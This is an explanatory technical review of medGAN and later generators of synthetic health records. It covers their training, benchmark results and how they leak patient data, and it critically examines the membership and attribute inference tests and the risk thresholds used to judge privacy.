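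The algorithm stops at convergence or after a fixed number of iterations, but a GAN may never converge. The tutorial illustrates this with a game in which one player lowers $xy$ by changing $x$ while the other raises it by changing $y$. If both players take very small steps at the same time, they circle the solution forever. A builder therefore has to choose a stopping point by testing the generated records. PyHealth saves a "best" version of the model whenever the discriminator's loss reaches a new low. This is a poor guide, because a low loss means that the discriminator can easily spot the artificial records.

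### Where real records enter the networks

Each network learns from patients by a different route:

- **Encoder:** It learns directly from real records in the first phase and has no further use afterwards.
- **Decoder:** It also learns directly from real records in the first phase. In the second, their influence reaches it only through the discriminator's gradient.
- **Discriminator:** It receives real records, and the averages of real batches, at every one of its updates. Over 1,000 epochs it processes each patient's record about a thousand times or more.
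- **Generator:** It never receives a real record. All it learns about patients comes through the discriminator and the decoder.

A hospital needs only the generator and the decoder to produce records. With MIMIC-III's 1,071 columns, the decoder has about 138,000 weights and the generator about 33,000, so about four fifths of the weights the hospital would need to share were trained directly on patient records. The decoder has 128 weights for each code's column, plus an offset. If only one patient has a code, that patient's record is the only one in the first phase of training that pushes those weights towards producing a 1.

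PyHealth's save function writes the encoder, decoder, generator and discriminator into one file, together with the list of codes. A hospital that shares this file unchanged gives the recipient two networks they don't need, the encoder and the discriminator, both trained directly on patient records.

Real data can also influence the synthetic records by routes other than the model's weights. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of medGAN that caps generated counts at the maximum in the training data, so a single patient with an extreme count can set the cap.

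### Tests of single codes and of prediction

Choi and colleagues trained each model on four fifths of the patients, generated as many artificial records as there were training records, and compared the two sets. For the tests on binary records, they used the Sutter PAMF and MIMIC-III data.

The first test, dimension-wise probability, compares how common each code is in the artificial and real records. For the PAMF data this gives a scatterplot of 615 points, one per code, which lie on the diagonal if the generator is perfect. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a basic check. Their independent sampling baseline draws each code separately at its real frequency, so it does very well on this test even though its artificial patients have unrelated diseases.

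Dimension-wise prediction tests whether artificial records preserve the relations between codes. The tester picks one code, such as 428 (heart failure), and trains two logistic regressions (simple statistical classifiers) to predict it from all the other codes, one using real records and the other using artificial ones. Both then predict the code for real patients in the remaining fifth. The tester compares their F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of actual cases found. If the scores are similar, the artificial records have preserved what the other codes reveal about heart failure. The tester repeats this for every code. Independent sampling fails this test because it ignores the relations between codes.

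To find out which parts of medGAN mattered, Choi and colleagues compared five versions:

| Version | Pre-trained autoencoder | Extra input to the discriminator | Batch normalisation and shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | No | None | No |
| GAN-P | Yes | None | No |
| GAN-PD | Yes | Distances between records | No |
| GAN-PA | Yes | Batch average | No |
| medGAN | Yes | Batch average | Yes |

The complete medGAN did best on both tests. Minibatch averaging greatly improved results on the probability test, especially on MIMIC-III. Minibatch discrimination did not seem to help, which Choi and colleagues attribute to the discrete data. Batch normalisation and shortcuts clearly helped, but every version had both or neither, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

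Minibatch averaging improves results on the probability test partly because it gives the discriminator the frequency of each code, which is what the test measures. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this link and call the improvement natural. The differences between the versions of medGAN were much smaller in the prediction test, which the averages do not directly address.

medGAN did not clearly beat older methods on binary data. A stacked restricted Boltzmann machine, a network of on/off units that generates a record by repeatedly resampling its units at random, matched medGAN on PAMF and may have been slightly better at prediction. On MIMIC-III it was slightly better for rare codes and at prediction, and slightly worse for common codes. Choi and colleagues think that its on/off units suit binary data. A variational autoencoder, which learns to generate records by compressing and rebuilding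 them with some randomness, was weaker on rare codes. Another baseline flipped each cell of a real record with probability 0.1, as a simple privacy measure. On PAMF this adds about 58 false codes to a patient who has 38 on average. Every generator predicted less well on MIMIC-III, which has fewer patients and emptier rows.

The evidence for medGAN is stronger on counts, which Choi and colleagues tested with the Sutter heart failure data. They left out the Boltzmann machine because the standard version produces only binary records. The variational autoencoder failed badly, producing records whose standard deviation was nine orders of magnitude smaller than medGAN's. To generate counts, medGAN needed only a change of activation functions to ReLU. It matched the average counts well and did best at prediction. For the five most frequent codes, its whole distribution of counts resembled the real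 one.

A generator that returned its training records unchanged would do well on all these tests, because every code would have the right frequency and both classifiers would learn the same thing. A high score therefore doesn't rule out severe memorisation, so a builder has to test for leaks separately.

### One doctor's blind review

Choi and colleagues also had a specialist in internal medicine score the realism of count records from the heart failure data on a scale from 1 to 10. The doctor saw 50 real and 50 artificial records, picked at random and shuffled together. Apart from several outliers, the scores for artificial records were similar to those for real ones.

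Some of the outliers lacked the drugs that their diagnoses called for, as did some real records because of missing data. The others combined conditions of both sexes, such as prostate cancer and menopausal disorders. The dataset has columns for diagnoses, drugs and procedures but none for sex, so the generator would have had to learn from the codes alone that these conditions do not go together. Choi and colleagues suggest filtering out such records with rules from medical knowledge.

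The review is weak evidence because it rests on one doctor and 50 artificial records. It also judged records individually, so it cannot show whether 30,000 of them contain the right mix of patients. Its most useful result was finding the mixed-sex records, which both statistical tests could miss because a few impossible patients hardly change the frequency of a code or the accuracy of a classifier. A researcher who found one such record would have good reason to distrust the rest.

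### Later attempts to reproduce medGAN

Choi and colleagues published medGAN's code, but Torfi and Fox, who developed the successor CorGAN, rewrote it in PyTorch because they "could not fully reproduce their results with their code", according to the *COR-GAN* code page. Their version handled only binary records, and a later benchmark adopted it, so medGAN's count mode dropped out of use. PyHealth's version is also binary.

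Jiang and colleagues restored the count mode and trained medGAN on MIMIC-III with all 6,955 ICD-9 codes, whereas Choi and colleagues had used 1,071 three-character categories. Training took less than an hour on one graphics processor. Of the five generators they compared, medGAN reproduced the code frequencies best, with an $R^2$ of 0.979 between real and artificial frequencies, where 1 is a perfect match. It also best reproduced how often each pair of the 50 most common codes occurred in the same patient, with a similarity of 0.982 between its table of pairs and the real one.

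A classifier could easily tell medGAN's records from real ones. Jiang and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to separate the two, and scored each generator from 0, where the classifier was always right, to 1, where it could only guess. medGAN scored 0.056, the lowest of the five generators. That corresponds to a classifier accuracy of about 97%, which is a serious fault even without a comparison to the others. The three generators that produce sequences of visits scored above 0.32, but against a different kind of classifier, so the gap is hard to interpret.

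Jiang and colleagues attribute a classifier's ability to tell medGAN's records from real ones to complex relations between codes that medGAN fails to capture. Another possible explanation is that only 2,429 of the 6,955 codes (34.9%) appeared in medGAN's sample, so a classifier can treat any of the others as a sign of a real patient. The sample was smaller than the training set, with 9,622 artificial patients against 45,517 real ones, and this alone would lose some rare codes. But HALO, a newer generator that produces records visit by visit, produced 3,849 codes in a sample of about the same size.

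Jiang and colleagues departed from the original recipe by using batches of 128 records instead of 1,000. A code that one patient in a hundred has is missing from more than a quarter of these smaller batches, so the batch average is a much rougher guide to how common the code is. As they describe it, the discriminator also judges the compressed form of a record instead of the complete record. Their results are therefore less certain to apply to medGAN as Choi and colleagues built it.

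Rounding may account for some of the missing codes. If the decoder's output for a rare code never reaches 0.5, the code never appears, however many records the hospital generates. PyHealth has an option that treats each output as a probability and draws a 0 or 1 at random, so an output of 0.02 produces the code in about one record in fifty. But it draws each code separately, so if the decoder returns 0.5 for both prostate cancer and a menopausal disorder, about a quarter of such records will contain both.

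## Choosing among medGAN's successors

medGAN left later designers several faults to repair. A classifier can easily tell its records from real ones, some records combine conditions that no patient could have, and a single row cannot hold a sequence of visits. Most successors keep the generator and the discriminator and replace one or two other parts. Hardly any of them limits how much one patient's record can change the output, so a hospital that picks a successor is mostly choosing the quality of its records.

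### New loss functions

In theory, medGAN's generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated records. This divergence reaches its maximum, $\log 2$, when the two sets of records don't overlap. They rarely overlap during training, because real rows contain only whole numbers and the decoder returns fractions. Suppose the data have a single column and every real patient has a 1 in it. A generator that always returns 0.3 and one that always returns 0.9 both have a divergence of $\log 2$, although 0.9 is much closer to the real value. An ideal discriminator rejects both with certainty, so its gradient doesn't show the generator how to improve. The $\log D$ version of the loss that Choi and colleagues used eases this problem but doesn't remove its cause.

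medBGAN keeps medGAN's networks and changes the generator's target. According to Yan and colleagues, its boundary-seeking loss directs the generator towards records near the discriminator's decision boundary, where the discriminator can only guess. medGAN's loss, by contrast, keeps rewarding the generator for pushing the discriminator's score towards 1.

medWGAN, which Yan and colleagues call WGAN, replaces the divergence with the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the generated records to turn them into the real ones. In the example it is 0.7 for the first generator and 0.1 for the second, so it shrinks steadily as the generator improves. Training uses an equivalent formula:

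$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_g) = \max_{\lVert D\rVert_L \le 1} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[D(G(z))]$$

The discriminator $D$ can now return any number instead of a probability. The Lipschitz constraint, $\lVert D\rVert_L \le 1$, means that its scores for two records can differ by at most the distance between those records. Without this limit, the discriminator could make the gap arbitrarily large by scaling up all its scores. In the example, the best discriminator is $D(x) = x$, which gives a gap of $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so the generator receives an equally strong push towards 1 whether it currently returns 0.3 or 0.9.

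A neural network does not obey the constraint by itself. Yan and colleagues' version of medWGAN enforces it crudely, by clipping every parameter of the discriminator to between −0.01 and 0.01, which also limits what the discriminator can represent. medWGAN as its designers published it adds a gradient penalty to the discriminator's loss instead:

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))] - \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\left[(\lVert \nabla D(\hat{x}) \rVert_2 - 1)^2\right]$$

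Here $\hat{x}$ is a random blend of a real record and a generated one, and $\lambda$ is usually 10. The last term grows as the discriminator's slope at $\hat{x}$ moves away from 1.

Neither method protects patients' privacy. Both limit how sharply the discriminator's score can change from one record to the next, but a single patient's record can still change the discriminator's weights by any amount that keeps the score within that limit.

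EMR-WGAN uses the Wasserstein loss and the gradient penalty, and removes the autoencoder, so the generator produces the row of codes directly. Its designers had observed that the autoencoder can hold back training once the loss is a better measure of distance. The discriminator uses layer normalisation, which averages across the units of a layer for one record at a time, so one patient's score no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

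### Categories, neighbouring codes and impossible records

medGAN's binary version treats every column as a separate yes or no. Many medical variables are choices from a list, such as the grade of a tumour, and if each grade has its own column, medGAN can return a tumour with two grades or none. MC-medGAN picks one option per variable using Gumbel-softmax, the smooth approximation that Choi and colleagues had rejected because a patient has many codes at once. A tumour has only one grade, so their objection does not apply here.

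*Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data* (Goncalves, Ray and colleagues, 2020) compared MC-medGAN with older statistical methods on records from SEER, a United States cancer registry. The data covered diagnoses between 2010 and 2015, with 169,801 records for breast cancer, 112,698 for respiratory cancers and 84,132 for lymphoma and leukaemia. With eight variables, MC-medGAN was the weakest on most measures of quality. With about 40 variables, some of which had more than a hundred possible values, it failed. Its breast cancer records contained on average only 16% of the values that each variable takes in the real data, while every other method reached at least 99%. At least one variable had the same value for every artificial patient.

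MC-medGAN also leaked the least in the larger breast cancer test, because records that resemble no real patients reveal little about them. A method that uses decision trees to predict each variable from the previous ones was among the best for quality but leaked much more. When an attacker guessed that a patient was in its training data because an artificial record matched exactly, the guess was right about 90% of the time, although the attacker missed many other patients in the data. A low leak score therefore means little until the builder has checked the quality of the records. MC-medGAN might have done better with more tuning, since Goncalves and colleagues tried only two network sizes and three learning rates.

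CorGAN replaces medGAN's plain layers with convolutional ones, which slide small filters along the row and combine neighbouring columns. This helps when related codes are neighbours, as the heart failure codes 428.0 and 428.23 are in the ICD-9 catalogue. Only later layers, which have a wider view, can link heart failure to high blood pressure (401.9). The version that Jiang and colleagues describe compresses each record to a single number, while medGAN uses 128. If that description is exact, it leaves very little room for variety in the synthetic records.

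HGAN addresses impossible records by accounting for constraints between features during training, for example by penalizing records of pregnant male patients. Choi and colleagues had suggested filtering such records out afterwards. A filter is simpler to build. Both methods catch only the errors that someone thought to list.

### Measurements over time

A row of codes cannot show a heart rate rising over a night in intensive care. *Generating synthetic mixed-type longitudinal electronic health records for artificial intelligent applications* (Li, Cairns and colleagues, 2023) presents EHR-M-GAN, which generates hourly measurements and treatments together for the last 24 hours of a patient's stay. Two autoencoders with some built-in randomness, one for each type of data, compress their inputs into a shared space. Two linked recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time, then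 generate both series, so a falling blood pressure can affect whether the artificial patient receives a drug to raise it.

Li and colleagues used three public intensive care databases with 141,488 patients. In MIMIC-III they used 78 measurements and 20 treatments, far fewer columns than medGAN's, and they warn that the method may not scale to thousands of sparse codes. To measure usefulness, they trained classifiers to predict changes in a patient's mechanical ventilation. On MIMIC-III, a classifier trained on real data had an AUC of 0.894 (here, roughly the chance of ranking a true case above a false one). The AUC was 0.740 for a classifier trained on EHR-M-GAN's data, and 0.823 when the generator also received the patient's outcome as an input.

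A membership attack on EHR-M-GAN did little better than guessing when the model had trained on 90% of the available patients, with an accuracy of 0.527. When the model had trained on only 20%, accuracy rose to 0.624, and the attack identified 73% of the patients in the training data. A small hospital, or one that trains a generator on patients with a single disease, should therefore expect more leakage than a large one.

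EHR-M-GAN also has an optional version with differential privacy. At $\varepsilon = 4$, classifiers trained on its data to predict the use of blood-pressure drugs had an AUC of 0.714, slightly below the 0.725 without differential privacy, while classifiers trained on real data reached 0.841. The guarantee is weak because Li and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.001 or less. The generator trained on about 19,800 MIMIC-III patients, so $\delta$ should be well below 0.00005. At 0.001, a procedure that published the complete records of about 20 of them would still satisfy the definition.

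*EHR-Safe* (Yoon, Mizrahi and colleagues, 2023) addresses other features of hospital data: varying numbers of visits, missing measurements, and numbers that cluster at a few values. Its generator also produces a mask, a row of zeros and ones that marks which values are missing. For clustered numbers, the method replaces each value with random numbers from a range whose width is proportional to the value's frequency. If 70% of patients have the value 2, they receive random numbers from a range 0.7 wide, and the program turns any generated number in that range back into a 2. A GAN with the Wasserstein loss and gradient penalty then learns to generate the compressed records.

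Yoon and colleagues got good results on the 90 MIMIC-III features they had selected for their link with mortality. The best classifier for predicting death had an AUC of 0.762 when trained on real data and 0.736 when trained on artificial data. They describe the privacy results as very close to ideal, which fits their membership attack (accuracy 0.496) better than their re-identification test. That test gave 0.061 on MIMIC-III and 0.085 on eICU, both about a quarter higher than the 0.049 and 0.068 for real records of patients outside the training data. They had also removed extreme values before training, so the test covers few of the patients who stand out most.

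Few of these generators come with a formal guarantee:

| Generator | Formal privacy guarantee |
|---|---|
| medBGAN, medWGAN, EMR-WGAN | None |
| DPGAN (medWGAN with added noise) | Differential privacy, but at $\varepsilon = 10{,}000$ in the benchmark below |
| MC-medGAN | None in the cancer registry comparison, which left differential privacy out |
| CorGAN | None in the version that Jiang and colleagues trained |
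| HGAN | None from its constraints, which concern impossible records |
| EHR-M-GAN | None in the main version; optional differential privacy with a weak $\delta$ |
| EHR-Safe | None, as Yoon and colleagues acknowledge; a builder could add DP-SGD at some cost in quality |

### A benchmark at two hospitals

Designers usually test their own generator against competing generators they have set up themselves, which Yan and colleagues call the self-assessment trap. They also often train each one only once. Yan and colleagues' benchmark compared medGAN, medBGAN, medWGAN (the version with clipped parameters), EMR-WGAN and DPGAN with a sampling baseline that, like Choi and colleagues' independent sampling, ignores relations between features.

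The comparison used two patient datasets. The University of Washington's has 188,743 people who had at least ten visits in the two years up to their latest one, and the task is to predict death within six months. Vanderbilt's has 20,499 people who tested positive for COVID-19 as outpatients, and the task is to predict hospital admission within 21 days. Vanderbilt's data also include age and seven measurements such as blood pressure. In both datasets, 70% of patients were used for training and 30% were held out for testing.

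Yan and colleagues trained each model five times and kept the three synthetic datasets that best matched the real frequency of each feature. This removed failed runs, but it also means that the results describe each model's better runs, and a hospital that trains a model only once may get a worse match. The datasets they kept were not necessarily better in other ways, since a model's rank on feature frequencies correlated only weakly with its rank on prediction.

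Twelve metrics followed, eight for usefulness and four for privacy:

- **Resemblance:** the frequency of each feature, the correlations between pairs, the mix of real and artificial patients in clusters, the number of codes per patient, and how often a diagnosis specific to one sex appears in the other.
- **Prediction:** classifiers trained on artificial data and tested on real data, the reverse, and whether both kinds of classifier rely on the same features.
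- **Privacy:** attribute inference, membership inference, identity disclosure, and a nearest-neighbour test for overfitting.

For each metric, they ranked all 18 datasets (three from each of six methods) and averaged each method's three ranks. A method's final score is a weighted sum of these averages, and possible scores run from 2 (best) to 17 (worst), with a mean of 9.5. The weights depend on the use: privacy gets about a fifth of the weight for education, 30% for developing medical AI, and half for testing hospital software, which outside engineers may carry out.

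| | Education, Washington | Education, Vanderbilt | Medical AI, Washington | Medical AI, Vanderbilt | Software, Washington | Software, Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medGAN | 10.5 | 11.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 9.3 |
| medBGAN | 8.0 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| medWGAN | 10.9 | **6.5** | 8.6 | **8.1** | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| EMR-WGAN | **5.6** | 7.5 | **6.3** | 8.6 | 9.5 | 10.8 |
| DPGAN | 13.2 | 11.0 | 12.3 | 8.5 | 11.1 | 9.5 |
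| Sampling baseline | 8.7 | 10.7 | 11.2 | 12.0 | **7.9** | **8.7** |

EMR-WGAN produced the most useful records overall. At Washington it was best on all seven usefulness metrics other than the frequency of single features, and at Vanderbilt it was best on five of those seven. In Yan and colleagues' scores for specific uses, EMR-WGAN came first for both education and medical AI at Washington, and medWGAN came first for both at Vanderbilt. They nevertheless conclude that EMR-WGAN suits education best and medWGAN suits medical AI best. Because the rankings differed by hospital, a builder cannot assume that the best model on another hospital's data will be the best on their own.

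The sampling baseline ranked first for software testing at both hospitals. Software testing mainly needs tables of the right size with the right share of empty cells. Independent draws can supply such tables and carry little information about individuals. The margins are small, though. At Vanderbilt, five of the six methods scored between 8.7 and 9.5, and three datasets per method are too few for a test of statistical significance.

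DPGAN, which adds noise to medWGAN, never scored better than medWGAN. Yan and colleagues infer that differential privacy brings little benefit, at least in their settings. But they had set $\varepsilon$ to 10,000, because lower values gave nearly useless data. The privacy bound is then a factor of $e^{10{,}000}$, a number with more than 4,300 digits, so DPGAN had the drawbacks of noise without a meaningful guarantee. The result shows that a private generator is hard to train on such data, but not whether a meaningful $\varepsilon$ would be worth the loss in data quality.

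Every method gave some sex-specific diagnoses to records of the wrong sex. In DPGAN's output, more than half of the records with prostate cancer were female. Women make up 55% of the Washington patients and 56% of Vanderbilt's, so DPGAN did about as badly as assigning sex at random. It failed to reproduce the link between sex and diagnosis even though these files, unlike Choi and colleagues' data, had a column for sex.

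Yan and colleagues also tried training separate generators for patients with and without the predicted outcome. They did this only with the Washington data, because Vanderbilt's training set contained too few admitted patients (541). In nearly every case, separate generators scored better overall than a single one, with a negligible rise in measured risk.

### How low the risks are

EMR-WGAN was useful, but it had the highest average risk on all four privacy metrics. Its worst scores were 0.152 for attribute inference, 0.276 for membership inference, 0.015 for identity disclosure and 0.020 for the nearest-neighbour test. Yan and colleagues consider all of these low and give several thresholds in support, but they acknowledge that the field has no consensus on acceptable risk.

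One rule divides the range from 0 to 1 into thirds and calls any score below 0.333 low risk. This makes little sense for membership inference, where the score is the F1 of the attacker's claims of membership. Because 70% of the test patients were members, an attacker who knows nothing and calls everyone a member gets an F1 of 0.82, which counts as high risk. An attacker who identifies 10% of members and makes no false claims would expose about 1,400 Vanderbilt patients, but would get an F1 of 0.18, which counts as low risk.

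Attribute inference has a related problem. The attacker knows a patient's sex, race and status for the 256 most common phecodes, finds the most similar artificial record and infers the remaining codes from it. Yan and colleagues average the F1 scores for the unknown codes, weighting each by its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A code found in one patient in a thousand counts about one sixtieth as much as a code found in one in five, so a leak of rare diagnoses barely changes the score. On the other hand, the score does not subtract what anyone could guess from general medical knowledge, so part of the 0.152 may not reflect a leak.

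Yan and colleagues take a second threshold from the EMR-WGAN paper, the higher of the risks that medBGAN and medWGAN posed in the same experiment. It is 0.152 for attribute inference and 0.242 for membership inference. EMR-WGAN's risk equals the first and exceeds the second at Vanderbilt. The standard is circular, because nobody had shown that the two older generators were safe, and if one of them leaked more, the threshold would rise.

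The limit for identity disclosure, 0.09, is the best justified because it follows guidance from the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada on sharing clinical data. EMR-WGAN's 0.015 is a sixth of it. But the test counts an attack as successful only if the attacker correctly infers at least 26 sensitive attributes at Vanderbilt or 27 at Washington, excluding values that most patients share. Learning only that Anna has HIV would not count. A quarter of Washington's patients have 13 codes or fewer, so the test could almost never count an attack on them as successful, even if the generator had copied their rows exactly.

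The nearest-neighbour test checks whether artificial records lie closer to training patients than to patients the generator never used. Its score is an average over everyone, and the threshold is 0.03. A generator that copied 2% of its training patients exactly and leaked nothing about the others would score about 0.02 at most, which is under the threshold. Among Vanderbilt's 14,349 training patients, the complete rows of 287 people would be public.

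None of this shows that EMR-WGAN copied any patient's record. Its scores could come from a safe generator or from one that exposes a few hundred people, and the thresholds cannot distinguish the two. The scores are more useful for comparing generators than for deciding whether one is safe to release.

### Autoregressive and diffusion models

Since about 2022, much of the work has moved from GANs to autoregressive models, which generate a patient's history one code at a time, each conditional on what came before, as language models do with text. These models have no discriminator, so they avoid the instability of adversarial training.

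Theodorou, Xiao and Sun (2023) introduced HALO, one of the strongest of these models, in *Synthesize high-dimensional longitudinal electronic health records via hierarchical autoregressive language model*. One part of HALO summarises all the patient's earlier visits. A second part goes through the codes for the current visit in a fixed order and draws a 0 or 1 for each, given the earlier visits and the codes it has already drawn. After drawing a 1 for prostate cancer, it can therefore reduce the probability of a menopausal disorder to nearly zero, which is impossible when a program draws each of medGAN's outputs separately.

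Theodorou and colleagues trained HALO on insurance claims from 929,268 outpatients, with 9,882 ungrouped ICD-10 codes. They compared it with SynTEG, a GAN that generates records one visit at a time. Real patients averaged 34 visits, HALO's 36 and SynTEG's 93. Classifiers trained on HALO's records recognised chronic diseases in real patients with 87.9% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for those trained on real records and 50.7%, about chance, for those trained on SynTEG's. HALO was worse at reproducing how often pairs of codes occur in the same visit, with an $R^2$ of 0.362 between real and synthetic frequencies.

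HALO's designers reported these results themselves. In June 2026, Jiang and colleagues ran the same tests on HALO, medGAN, CorGAN and PromptEHR (an autoregressive model that starts from a patient's age and sex), using MIMIC-III. They also tested a small version of GPT-2, a general language model, with ICD-9 codes as its words. Their comparison is not wholly independent, since Jimeng Sun co-wrote it and the papers on medGAN, PromptEHR and HALO.

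| | Generates visits | $R^2$ of code frequencies | Similarity of code pairs (50 commonest codes) | Share of the 6,955 codes that appear | Membership attack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medGAN | No | 0.979 | 0.982 | 34.9% | 0.493 | Under 1 hour |
| CorGAN | No | 0.624 | 0.843 | 21.1% | 0.527 | Under 1 hour |
| PromptEHR | Yes | 0.866 | 0.836 | 25.5% | 0.522 | 16 hours |
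| GPT-2 | Yes | 0.873 | 0.959 | 32.3% | 0.529 | 2 hours |
| HALO | Yes | 0.955 | 0.976 | 55.3% | 0.514 | Under 6 hours |

For common codes in flat rows, medGAN is still the best of the five. Jiang and colleagues point out that its task is easier, because it pools all of a patient's codes instead of dividing them into visits. HALO comes close to medGAN on both measures of frequency, covers far more of the rare codes, and is the better choice for a builder who needs visits or rare diagnoses. The plain GPT-2 model came close to the specialised PromptEHR on code frequencies and clearly beat it on pairs, with an eighth of the training time. All five models did badly on the rarest codes, and the three sequence models made visits too short, averaging 8 to 9 codes where real visits average 11.

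MIMIC-III is a poor test of whether a model can follow an illness over time because its patients average 1.27 visits, and most have only one. The advantage of sequence models may well be larger on outpatient data, such as the claims data used for HALO.

Jiang and colleagues found that PromptEHR's original implementation copies half of a real patient's diagnosis codes into each artificial record so that code frequencies match those in the real data. This links each artificial record to one real person, which synthetic data are supposed to avoid. Jiang and colleagues removed this step and instead raised the probability of codes that are common in the training data. The privacy figure in the table applies only to their version, so a hospital that downloads the original should check for the copying step before using it.

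None of the five models had a formal privacy guarantee. Jiang and colleagues conclude that none memorised its training data to a significant degree, because their attack was barely better than guessing. The attack classifies a patient as part of the training data if an artificial record lies unusually close to the patient's own. Its accuracy against GPT-2 was 0.529 and varied by only 0.004 across resamples, so the small leak is probably real. The attack also became more accurate against nearly every model when they shifted the test towards rarer codes. A model that reproduces more of the rare diagnoses, as researchers would want, may therefore expose more of the patients who have them.

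The comparison omits CEHR-GPT and RawMed, two other autoregressive generators, so it can't be used to rank them. It also omits diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from records step by step and then generate new records starting from pure noise. Jiang and colleagues name two diffusion models for health records, EHRDiff and TimeDiff, as candidates for later versions of their benchmark. They add that general diffusion models for tables are hard to adapt to thousands of sparse codes.

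## The privacy tests in the medGAN paper

Choi and colleagues ran both privacy experiments on binary code vectors from MIMIC-III. As in their quality tests, they trained on four-fifths of the patients, about 37,200, and held out the other 9,300. They generated as many artificial records as there were training patients. In both experiments the attacker has the artificial records but no access to the generator.

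### The attribute inference test

The first experiment measures how well an attacker who knows part of a patient's row can guess the rest. It has five steps.

1. Pick 1% of the training records at random, about 370 patients.
2. For each patient, pick some columns at random and give the attacker their values.
3. Find the $k$ artificial records that agree best with the patient in those columns.
4. In every other column, let the $k$ records vote. If most of them have the code, the attacker guesses that the patient has it too.
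5. Compare the guesses with the patient's real row, and average the results over all the patients.

The results take the form of two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of the patient's unknown diagnoses that the attacker finds. Precision is the share of the guessed diagnoses that the patient really has. Here is an invented example with $k = 3$, in which the attacker knows that Anna has high blood pressure and heart failure:

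| | 042 HIV | 250 diabetes | 272 blood fats | 401 high blood pressure | 428 heart failure | 584 acute kidney failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Artificial record 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Artificial record 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Artificial record 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker's guess | 0 | 1 | 1 | known | known | 0 |

The attacker does not know three of Anna's diagnoses. The vote finds one of them, raised blood fats, but misses the other two, including HIV, so sensitivity is 1/3, or 33%. The attacker guessed two diagnoses and got one right, so precision is 50%.

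On MIMIC-III, an attacker who knew 8 to 16 of the 1,071 columns had a sensitivity below 10% and a precision below 20%. Choi and colleagues then fixed the number of known columns at 16 and varied the number of artificial records, which made little difference. The strongest attack generally used only the nearest record, and its sensitivity stayed below 25%. A larger $k$ probably hurts the attacker because most codes are rare, and a code loses the vote if fewer than half of the neighbours have it.

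These figures are less reassuring than they look because the attacker knew very little. The average patient in this file has only 11 codes, and the chance that 16 random columns contain none of them is about 85%. In that case, the attacker knows only 16 diseases that the patient does not have. Roughly 30,000 of the 37,200 artificial records will fit that description equally well, so the "nearest" record is an arbitrary pick from among them.

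A test that gives the attacker so little information would not detect a leak even if the generator returned its training file. Anna's complete row would be in the output, but an attacker who knew 16 zeros and broke ties at random would have about one chance in 30,000 of picking it, so sensitivity would be low, as it was for medGAN. This version of the test does not model the colleague or neighbour a hospital has reason to worry about, who would know some of Anna's actual diagnoses.

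### Learning about patients and leaking about one person

A high score would have been just as hard to interpret, because anyone can guess some of Anna's diagnoses from general medical knowledge.

Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues illustrate the point with a smoker in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021). Medical research has shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who hears that 40-year-old Mr. S smokes can conclude that his risk is raised. Researchers established that link before he was born, without his data, so they did not violate his privacy. Francis and Wagner give another example in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025). If 98% of construction workers are men, an attacker who guesses "male" for each construction worker in a dataset is right 98% of the time without learning anything from their records.

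The way to separate such guesses from leaks is to run the same attack on non-members. Whatever the attacker can guess about people outside the training data must come from general patterns, and only the excess among members can be a leak. Tapre (2026), in *Limits of Per-Group Privacy Gates for Synthetic Tables*, expresses the excess as

$$\text{adjusted risk} = \frac{r - p}{1 - p}$$

where $r$ is the attacker's success rate on members and $p$ the rate on non-members. The denominator is the room for improvement that general knowledge leaves. These three generators are invented, and the success rate is precision:

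| Invented generator | Precision on members | Precision on non-members | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 58% | 5% |
| B | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| C | 18% | 6% | 13% |

A test that uses only members gives A and B the same score, although A has learned general medical patterns and B has memorized patient records. Generator C would pass the medGAN test because its precision is below 20%, yet the attacker is right three times as often about members as about other people. Choi and colleagues ran the attack only on training records, so their figures are consistent with either a generator like C or one with 18% precision for both groups.

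The missing comparison can reverse a result. Francis and Wagner describe a 2014 attack on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The attack improved precision by 22% over guessing from how common each value was, and its designers concluded that the model was leaking. They had also run it on patients outside the training data but did not recognise that this was the better baseline. Against that baseline, the improvement was 3%.

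Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tested published attribute inference attacks on classifiers. In three of four settings, three of the attacks did worse than a rule that always guesses the most common value.

The medGAN test has produced misleadingly high scores. Goncalves and colleagues applied it to breast cancer records with eight variables. One of their generators drew each variable separately, so it could hardly store anyone's combination of values. An attacker using the nearest artificial record still uncovered the unknown values in 67% of cases, compared with 74% for the highest-scoring generator. Most of this apparent disclosure occurs because a few values dominate these variables.

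Researchers now add the control. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) uses nearest neighbours to guess one missing attribute at a time, much as Choi and colleagues did, but compares the success rate with a baseline learned from separate data. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports the recommendations of an expert panel that included Bradley Malin, one of medGAN's authors. The panel agreed that attribute disclosure applies only to members and that a comparison with non-members is meaningful. It also said that a higher success rate on members matters only if the guesses are good in absolute terms, which favours medGAN. An attacker who is wrong four times out of five has learned little, even if the same attack does worse on non-members. That defence is weaker here than elsewhere, because an attacker with more useful knowledge might be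 wrong less often.

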